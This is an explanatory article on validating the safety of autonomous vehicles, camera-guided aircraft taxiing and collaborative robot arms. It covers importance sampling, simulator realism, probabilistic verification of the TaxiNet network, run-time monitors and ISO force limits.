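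Deploying cars in small stages limits how many people a bad car can hurt before someone stops it, and less serious crashes can give an earlier warning. Waymo's benchmark predicts about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles at the human rate, so a car with five times that rate would have nearly 200 in its first 10 million miles. But some dangerous faults barely affect that count. When a Cruise car ran over a woman and then dragged her, the dragging injured her further but did not add to the number of injury crashes.

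## Simulated traffic built to make rare crashes frequent

Measuring a rare crash rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, most of them uneventful. In simulation, engineers can make dangerous moments much more frequent. But a car that often crashes in deliberately dangerous traffic may still be very safe in ordinary traffic, so the engineers also have to work out how often each dangerous moment would arise on a real road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive dangerously around an automated car at well-chosen moments, then converted the crash count into a crash rate for normal traffic.

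### Counting a crash as a fraction of a crash

The conversion relies on importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. Let *x* stand for everything the surrounding cars do in one run. It has probability *P*(*x*) in ordinary traffic and *Q*(*x*) in the altered traffic. After *n* runs in the altered traffic, the estimated crash probability is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

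where *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The ratio *P*/*Q* is the run's weight. Suppose that at some moment an ordinary driver would cut in sharply one time in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one time in 10. A crash that follows the cut-in counts as 0.0001/0.1, or a thousandth of a crash. When a run contains several such moments, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. The estimate is right on average as long as every run that could end in a crash in ordinary traffic can also occur in the altered traffic.

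Altering the traffic can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In ordinary simulated traffic, the relative error of an estimated crash probability *p* after *n* runs is about 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes. If the car crashes once in a million runs, those 100 crashes take about 10⁸ runs. Suppose the altered traffic causes a crash once in a hundred runs, and every crash has the same weight, 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or 1/10,000. The estimate is then the share of runs that crash multiplied by this weight. An error of 10 per cent still takes about 100 crashes, but these take only about 10⁴ runs.

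In practice the weights differ. In the cut-in example, each time the driver could have cut in and did not, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. A crash after the twentieth opportunity therefore counts about seven times as much as the same crash after the first. The more the weights vary, the more runs the estimate requires. If engineers alter the behavior of many cars at every moment, the variation can grow exponentially and cancel the reduction in runs, so Feng and colleagues changed as little of the traffic as they could.

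### How the background cars learn

The simulator moves the traffic forward in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step:

1. Every background car has a probability for each of 33 moves: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The probabilities come from recordings of human drivers in Michigan.
2. A criticality measure gives a cautious estimate of the chance that the tested car will crash within about a second. Usually this is negligible, and all the cars choose their moves with the ordinary probabilities.
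3. When the risk is not negligible, the measure picks out one background car and its most dangerous move. A neural network sets the probability of that move, anywhere from 0.001 to 0.999. The car's other moves share the remaining probability in their usual proportions.
4. The simulator multiplies the run's weight by the ratio of the ordinary probability to the altered one.

The network learns its probabilities by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Rewarding it simply for causing crashes would not work, because it could settle on one easy kind of crash and leave the others as rare as before. Its reward is instead zero when a run ends safely and negative after a crash:

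*r* = −*I* × *W*(network) × *W*(training)

Here *W*(network) is the weight the run would have under the network's current probabilities, and *W*(training) is its weight under the probabilities that generated it. Averaged over many runs, the penalty equals the variance of the crash estimate plus a constant. The penalty is therefore lowest, on average, when each kind of crash is frequent enough that none has an outsized weight.

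During training, the chosen car makes its dangerous move with a fixed probability of 1 per cent, regardless of the network's output. When Feng and colleagues instead used the network's changing probabilities to generate the training runs, the resulting traffic gave too low an estimate of the crash rate. If the network stops selecting a dangerous move, the crashes that move would cause no longer appear in training, so the network isn't penalised for missing them.

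The word "dense" in the title refers to the training data. At most moments, nothing a background car can do will affect whether a crash follows, so the data from those moments only add noise. Feng and colleagues deleted these data and joined the remaining critical moments together. They tested the idea on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, where it removed 80.5 per cent of whole runs and 99.3 per cent of time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

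### Two thousand times fewer runs

Feng and colleagues counted how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. The first three rows below come from pure simulation. For the last two, a real Lincoln MKZ drove among virtual cars on test tracks in Michigan.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
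| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the altered traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per run, a factor of about 20,000. Roughly 9,400 runs would have been enough with equal weights, but the weights were unequal, so the test needed about ten times as many.

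For this highway, the researchers also ran the ordinary simulation 234 million times to check the weighted results. The two agreed, within the precision of the estimates, on the rate of each type of crash and on the difference in speed at impact, which is strong evidence that the re-weighting works. Without retraining, the same altered traffic also produced an accurate crash rate for a second driving model, and did so about a thousand times faster than ordinary simulation. This helps a developer who has to test a new software version every few weeks.

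The speed-ups make the track results look more impressive than they are. With the full traffic model, the real car would have had to drive around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues used a simpler model based on standard formulas for following and changing lanes. The crash rates from the track apply only to that simpler traffic. The car also received the positions of the virtual cars by radio and did not have to detect them, so the tests covered its planning, steering and brakes but could not have revealed a fault like the one in Tempe, where the software kept changing its label for a pedestrian.

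### Looking for failures without a rate

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose typical or dangerous situations and check how the car handles each one. Like most simulated safety testing, it does not try to estimate a crash rate. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds ranges, for example a gap of 5 to 40 metres and a speed difference of up to 30 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

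The logical level usually allows far too many combinations to test, and random sampling seldom hits the dangerous ones. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to propose scenarios from the system's requirements and a second to criticise them. After each simulation, the first model either varies a scenario that caused trouble or proposes a new one. The method then groups the failures by their triggering conditions, which ISO 21448 requires developers to identify. It found more hazards than the baseline techniques.

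Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learner to search for failures. The learner controls the tested car's surroundings and earns a reward when the car fails. Koren and colleagues applied the method to cars in 2018, with a reward that also favours more likely failures. Feng and colleagues used a similar search for crashes to test dense training. Their network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points per crash. In one crash it found, three cars together boxed in the tested car.

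An engineer can learn a lot from that crash, but not how often it would happen, since three drivers may act that way once in ten million miles or once in a billion. If a car fails 50 of 1,000 chosen scenarios, the 5 per cent is not a crash rate, because it depends on which scenarios the engineers picked. To calculate a crash rate from it, they would need to know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic and what share of all dangerous situations the thousand cover. Searches are still better early in development, when the aim is to find and fix faults. Importance sampling is used later, to estimate how often the finished car will crash.

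### Whether simulated results match real ones

Both approaches depend on a simulator that behaves like the real world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence, while faults in the simulator raise false alarms that lead engineers to investigate problems the car does not have.

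*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation models on the same routes in a laboratory room, using a small wheeled robot, and in a virtual copy made by scanning the room, for 810 runs in total. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18. Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. The virtual robot slid along walls when it hit them, which the models had learned to use to cut corners, while the real robot stopped when it touched something.

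With sliding switched off and no artificial noise in the robot's movements, the correlation rose to 0.84. On a score that also rewards short routes, the simulator ranked 5 of 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, down from 9. These figures probably overstate the simulator's accuracy, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings from 22 combinations using the same nine models and the same room. But the fault was real, and exposing it took 40 hours of driving a robot around cardboard boxes, which no amount of extra simulation could have replaced.

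*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even larger change. Across four tasks with robot arms and fingers, scores on a standard simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so models that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. When the simulations were set up to match the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

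*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 213 real car drives with simulations reconstructed from their recordings. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for the distance to the nearest vehicle and for how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. Part of this agreement may come from the scenes, since a car on a crowded street is close to other vehicles however it drives. In the same study, the correlation for how accurately a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed was only 0.07.

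Luo and colleagues do not ask anyone to trust the simulator outright. They use it to sharpen an average that real tests have already estimated:

*μ̂* = mean(*F*) − *β* [mean(*G*) − mean(*G′*)]

*F* is the result of each real drive, *G* is the simulated result for the same drive, and *G′* is the set of simulated results for a larger set of other drives. The factor *β* depends on how closely *F* and *G* agree. If the simulator always overstates distances by a metre, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. With this correction, 138 real drives through intersections gave an average distance to the nearest vehicle as precise as 807 real drives would have given without it.

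The method works for everyday quantities, but it cannot validate a simulated crash rate. Nearly every real drive ends without a crash, so *F* would be zero for almost every drive, leaving almost nothing to compare with the simulator's crashes. Luo and colleagues describe measuring such extremes as a separate part of validation.

### Simulators built on learned world models

Since 2025, developers have increasingly replaced hand-built simulators with world models, neural networks that generate the next sensor readings from earlier readings and the latest action of the car or robot. Robot researchers have compared these models with reality more often than car makers have, because a robot arm can fail without doing much damage.

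Most of the comparisons suggest that simulated tests can rank systems much as real ones do. *RoboWorld* (2026) ranked eight control programs in nearly the same order as a leaderboard based on real robots, and the match improved with more simulated trials. *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates whole simulated scenes, reports a correlation of 0.91 with real success rates on three tasks. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 after extra training on recordings of the real tasks.

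The scores are less reliable than the rankings. Before that extra training, the world models in the *WEAVER* study made the robots look worse than they were. Those in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy, and the simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also gave slightly inflated scores. The latter paper argues that this does little harm, because a program that does much better in the simulator will probably do better in reality too. That helps a developer choose between two programs, but not decide whether one of them is safe enough. If three robots succeed in 90, 80 and 70 per cent of simulated trials and in 60, 50 and 40 per cent of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the best robot fails four times as often in reality as in the simulator.

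Evidence for cars is thinner. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a report on one such driving simulator, mentions that road testers noticed improvements in a car trained in it, but gives no measurements. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, which gives no figures, early studies by the British developer Wayve found that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely mirrored real driving. EVMagz reports that Wayve and the University of Warwick have a government-funded project to find out whether such models are fit for formal safety evaluation. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

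Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the other road users or describe a scene in words, and the examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. This is scenario-based testing with many more scenarios. It does not produce a crash rate, because weighting the results requires the probability of each scene both on real roads and in the simulation, and nobody knows either probability for a scene that someone requested.

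A world model is also likely to be least accurate when simulating crashes, where accuracy matters most for safety tests. The training data for *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a world model for cars and robots, included 5.4 million driving samples but only about 12,000 clips from public sources of events such as collisions, plus some 66,000 artificial examples of physical cause and effect. A method that steers the simulation towards crashes therefore moves it away from most of the training data.

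### When the simulated people are wrong

A simulator can produce realistic images and still have unrealistic traffic. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a driving program produced almost the same plans from generated images as from the real ones. Its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and its decision to go or stop agreed in 99 per cent of frames. But the other road users in that simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls such events "ghost" collisions, and found far fewer of them when the surrounding traffic could react.

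Errors like this bias a crash estimate, and more runs do not remove the bias. Importance sampling reweights the results to represent ordinary traffic, but the *P*(*x*) in its formula is only a model of that traffic. As the number of runs grows, the estimate converges on the crash rate in the modelled traffic, even if the rate on real roads is different.

Suppose that drivers make a dangerous cut-in on 2 of every 100,000 real trips, and the car crashes in 5 per cent of those cases, so its true crash rate from this cause is one in a million trips. If the traffic model has drivers cutting in half as often, the estimate will converge to one in two million. If one simulated run in a hundred ends in a crash and all crashes have equal weights, 10⁴ runs give an estimate with a margin of error of about 10 per cent. Increasing the number of runs to 10⁸ reduces the margin to 0.1 per cent, but the estimate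 is still half the true rate.

Behaviour that the model leaves out is worse, because it has zero probability and can never add to the estimate. Feng and colleagues used the traffic simulator SUMO, whose built-in drivers are designed never to crash, so they had to replace those drivers with ones modelled on the Michigan recordings. They call their results unbiased, meaning that the results agree on average with ordinary runs of that model. They also write that tests in the modelled traffic can represent a car's real-world safety, but their experiments do not support that. The simulations varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but had no pedestrians, and the recordings show drivers reacting to other people rather than to robotaxis.

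Researchers have paid much more attention to what simulated sensors record than to how simulated people behave. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 105 addressed perception and 50 addressed the realism of other traffic, but only 12 dealt with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Just 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. The draft UN regulation on automated driving calls for manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible, but they will find little published work on human behaviour to help them do so.

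The most direct way to check a simulator would be to compare the crash rate it predicts for a fleet with the fleet's record on the road. Until recently, no fleet had driven far enough for this comparison. Waymo's figures now imply about 180 injury crashes. That is enough to show whether a simulator's predicted rate of injury crashes overall is off by half, but not enough to show this for deaths or collisions with pedestrians.

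## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: deriving system safety from component errors

Engineers can estimate how often a system fails by simulating the whole system many times. If the system is simple enough, they can instead calculate its failure rate from the measured errors of its components. Researchers often try such calculations on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network developed at Boeing. TaxiNet uses a camera image of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. A controller then uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft.

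In the version of the system that *SAVER* (2024) describes, the camera sits on the right wing of a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. The steering angle is −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*, where *p* is the estimated distance from the centreline and *θ* is the estimated heading error. With correct estimates, an aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it steers back by 8.1 degrees. If the network instead estimates 1 metre and no heading error, the same aircraft steers back by only 0.7 degrees.

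### Replacing the network with a table

Nobody can write equations for every image a camera might take. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore removed the camera and network from their model and substituted a table of how often the network errs. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and sorted its answers into five bands of position and three of heading. The heading results were:

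| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Simple rules describe how the controller chooses left, right or straight ahead and how the aircraft moves to a new band in response. These rules and the table form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure, where the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or has turned more than 35 degrees.

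An invented version with three states shows the arithmetic. The aircraft is centred, off-centre or off the taxiway. The network misreads 10 per cent of images when the aircraft is centred and 30 per cent when it is off-centre. Each misreading moves the aircraft one state outwards, and each correct reading returns it to the centre or keeps it there. The transition probabilities are:

| From | To centred | To off-centre | To off the taxiway |
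|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Off-centre | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Off the taxiway | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An aircraft that starts at the centre has a 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent, probability of leaving the taxiway within two moves. Within three moves, it can also stay centred once before drifting off-centre and then leaving the taxiway, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 and brings the total to 5.7 per cent. For *n* moves, the model checker multiplies the starting distribution by the *n*th power of this matrix. After ten moves, the probability is about 23 per cent.

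### Results with and without a run-time monitor

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time monitor that checks for signs of error inside the network. An algorithm used 5,554 other images to find rules, each a combination of neuron values that had always accompanied an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule had eight conditions and matched 755 images, all with such an error. When a new image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. The system stops after discarding ten images in a row.

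In the published model, an aircraft that starts centred and straight needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. It almost always leaves on the right:

| Move | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right, away from the centreline | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Goes straight on instead of turning back | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Goes straight on again and leaves the taxiway | 17.2% | 11.1% |
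| All three | 0.91% | 0.39% |

Leaving on the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points. The probability of turning too far within three moves falls from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent. The monitor raises the share of correct headings only from 70 to 76 per cent, yet it more than halves the probability of both kinds of failure, because an aircraft fails only after several errors in a row and their probabilities multiply. The calculation also shows developers that most of the danger starts when the network reports a left heading for an aircraft that is going straight, and continues because the network is poor at recognising a right heading.

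The very low probability of an emergency stop, which Păsăreanu and colleagues take as a sign that the monitor works well, depends on their model treating each image as independent of the others. The monitor discards 17.9 per cent of images, so under this assumption the probability of discarding ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the model also holds the aircraft still while the camera takes another image. A camera facing low sun will probably produce ten similar images, and the monitor may well discard them all.

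### Modelling the images instead

Katz, Corso and colleagues, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), kept the images in the analysis. They trained a second network to generate a taxiway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers for other differences between images. They then joined this generator to the controller network, which produced a single network with a handful of inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verification tool can bound the combined network's steering command for every position within a small region and every image the generator can produce there, then use those bounds to calculate where the aircraft could go over time.

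The proof covers every image the generator can produce, including rare ones, whereas the error table gives only a probability. But the method needed drastic simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16, and replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof also does not cover a shadow or a patch of snow that the generator never produces. The error table can be built for a network of any size because it requires only the network's outputs.

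### Contracts between the parts

Engineers can also divide the safety proof among the system's parts. An assume-guarantee contract specifies the range a part's outputs will stay within as long as its inputs stay within stated bounds. The network's contract might guarantee a position estimate accurate to 1 metre on a dry taxiway in daylight, and the controller's might guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if the estimate is that accurate. If both guarantees hold, the aircraft will stay on the taxiway in those conditions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that such contracts also cover sensor quality, delays and uncertainty, and that a part report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

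Nobody can prove that the network meets its guarantee, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked backwards in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They assumed the network could give any answer and computed the weakest restriction on its answers that would keep the aircraft safe. For example, when the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and heading right, three of the nine possible answers are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. A test based on this restriction would ignore harmless errors that lower an ordinary accuracy score.

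The restriction can also serve as a run-time monitor that stops the aircraft at the network's first unacceptable output. With this monitor, the modeled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. But the longer the aircraft taxis, the closer the probability that the network violates the restriction gets to 1, although this happens more slowly with a more accurate network. The guarantee therefore depends on stopping the aircraft, which is tolerable on a quiet taxiway, just as stopping a robot arm is tolerable when someone comes too close.

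The guarantee also depends on how the model represents movement. The monitor receives only the network's answers, which are enough because the modelled aircraft starts from a known place and each command has an exact effect. A crosswind on a real taxiway would make those effects inexact.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that corrects the steering instead of stopping the aircraft. At each step, the filter computes a range of states the aircraft could be in, assuming a limit on how much the image is disturbed, and chooses a command that is safe for the whole range. In one simulation, deliberately altered images could steer an unprotected aircraft out of bounds, while the filter kept it on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds per step. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances larger than the assumed limit.

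### From a safety target to a permitted miss rate

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses the same reasoning to derive a neural network's permitted error rate from the numerical safety target of an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to look for No Entry signs at airports and warns the pilots when it finds one. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, an earlier safety assessment classed a missing warning as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. That assessment allotted the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, which Pai halves because an average flight passes two signs.

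The detector has time for 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is 0.124. Pai requires 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten could thus be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

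Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that tests of the finished detector must use realistic sequences. Pai is right about the tests but understates the problem with the requirements. Because detector errors tend to persist from frame to frame, a network might miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and detect the other signs in every image. It would meet the per-image requirement but miss signs 500 times as often as the target allows.

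Only tests of whole approaches would expose this. Showing a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, by the formula for failure-free driving. Pai calculates that at least 26,393 independent test images are needed, and 12 images from one approach do not count as 12 independent images.

### Errors measured on a sample

The accuracy of TaxiNet's error table depends on the images used to produce it. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that these images are a representative sample and that the mix of images does not change over time. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for chance variation in the sample, but the computation became too slow beyond four time steps.

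The table can underestimate the probability of errors that are missing from the sample. Among 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, the network never reported a right heading, so the table gives that error a probability of zero. The true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This error can make the controller turn the aircraft further left, past the 35-degree limit.

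Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, checked such calculations against simulated driving. A car approached a stationary vehicle from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and braked when its detector found the vehicle. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The researchers had used 181,000 images to measure the detector's hit rate in bands of distance. When they treated the measured rates as exact, the true probability of stopping safely never fell within the calculated range, however wide or narrow the bands.

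They then widened the range for each hit rate twice, once for chance variation and once because a detector's performance changes between the far and near ends of a band. With both adjustments, the calculated range for the system included the true probability at every band width. But in a separate test with an artificial detector, wide bands made the range very broad. They also calculated the ranges as if the images were independent, although all 181,000 came from 500 drives.

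### Bright and dark taxiways

Lighting shows what can go wrong when a table averages over different conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading was right in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the probability of failure over 40 time steps for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight:

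| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Single table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table in effect picks the lighting at random at every step, although real lighting barely changes within a minute. This overstates the danger on a bright taxiway by a factor of ten and understates it on a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute figures too literally because the model is coarse, but the difference between bright and dark is too large to ignore.

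They also give a rule for combining stretches of taxiing in any order. If each stretch fails with probability at most ε from any acceptable starting condition, and an aircraft that survives it is again in an acceptable condition, then the probability of a failure anywhere in *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*. They proved that these conditions hold with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark stretches of 20 steps, which gives a bound of 67 per cent for three stretches. The rule was more useful for a simulated model racing car. On straight track, ε was zero from a wide range of starting positions, so any number of straight segments is safe in the model.

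### Images unlike the sample

Splitting the images works only for conditions that somebody thought to collect. The usual proposal for other conditions is out-of-distribution detection, a run-time check for inputs unlike the data used in development. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possible gaps with a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign for which it had enough examples. Out-of-distribution detection is least able to catch this last case because the image itself looks ordinary.

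A blurred camera, a loose mounting or heavier rain than the designers expected can produce unfamiliar images. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using models that link images with text to identify which conditions are missing from a set of test images, and to monitor the camera in operation. The paper presents this as an idea and reports no error rates.

The TaxiNet monitor does have measurable error rates, although it checks for signs of a wrong answer rather than for unfamiliar images. It discarded 1,143 of the 3,333 images that the network put in the wrong one of the three heading bands, and missed the other 2,190, about two thirds. It also discarded 840 of the 7,775 images that the network put in the correct band. Some of those 840 may have been rightly discarded, because the monitor's rules also target errors in position and smaller errors in heading.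 The images came from the same collection that the analysis assumes to be representative, so the monitor could perform worse in unfamiliar conditions.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. Of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. At ten images a second, the detector raises a false alarm about every ten seconds.

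Waiting for several flagged images in a row would remove the brief false alarms, but it takes time. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline needs about nine seconds to drift 8 metres sideways, so there is time to wait for a few more images. Cars often have too little time for this. In Tempe, Uber's test car travelled about 18 metres in the one second that its software withheld braking to guard against false alarms.

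## Robot arms that share a workspace with people

A robot arm fixed to a workbench can usually stop within a fraction of a second, and a stopped arm rarely endangers anyone, so engineers have a simpler fallback than they do for a car in traffic. Factories traditionally used cages to keep people away from robot arms, but many arms now work without cages, passing parts to a person or assembling a product next to someone. Engineers who install such an arm have to show either that it will stop before anyone touches it or that any contact will be gentle enough not to cause injury.

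### Why testing the arm is not enough

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. Part 2, which has a new edition (ISO, 2025), covers the "robot application", meaning the robot together with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. Manufacturers often market light arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots", but ISO avoids that term in Part 2, writing that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that people who believe such arms are inherently safe may take too few precautions.

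Even the gentlest arms can be dangerous with the wrong tool. Part 1 now has a Class I for arms with no more than 10 kg of moving parts, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 5 kg. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, note that 50 N is below the threshold of pain for every part of the body in the study behind the standard's limits. Spread over at least 0.5 cm², that force produces a pressure of at most 100 N/cm². If the integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a production line, fits a screwdriver with a tip of 0.1 cm², the arm still meets every requirement of its class, but the same force produces 500 N/cm². That is more than four times the limit of 110 N/cm² that *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives for the face.

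The risk also depends on the workpiece. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

A weak part can also limit how reliably the machine stops. Engineers rate each safety function from a to e, where e is the least likely to fail dangerously. A Class I arm's safety functions need only reach level b, while those of other arms normally have to reach d. Ferraro and colleagues consider a protective stop that depends on both a level b arm and a level c gripper. Unless engineers know the failure rate of each part, the stop rates no higher than b, which is too low for a high-risk task. The integrator then has to improve the arm's stop function or add an independent one.

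Part 2 applies to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes robots that serve the public and does not cover movement hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile base.

### Limits based on pain

According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the rules require safety measures that either prevent collisions or keep the force and pressure of a collision below limits for each region of the body. The second approach is called power and force limiting. The limits first appeared in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 standard adopted them unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues.

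Most of the limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a flat metal probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The limit is 65 N for the face and 140 N for the hand. These figures apply to slow or sustained contact, such as when a robot arm traps a hand against a table. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows twice the force, because people tolerate a brief load better.

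To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass *m*ᵣ, the body part has an effective mass *m*ₕ, and the spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is fully compressed and both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the spring has stored an energy of ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed of impact and *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, so the highest permitted speed is

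*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

If an arm has an effective mass of 10 kg and the hand it might hit is free to recoil, the arm may move at about 1.4 m/s without exceeding the hand's impact limit of 280 N. This calculation uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm for the person, the values that *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* used in collision tests. If the integrator has put a solid fixture where the hand rests against it and can't recoil, the reduced mass *μ* rises from 0.57 kg to the arm's full 10 kg, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.3 m/s.

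Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's collision model omits this second case, and recommend using the stricter formula wherever something could pin a person in place. They also question the specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. In experiments they cite, this estimate was often too cautious, but it underestimated the danger in some postures.

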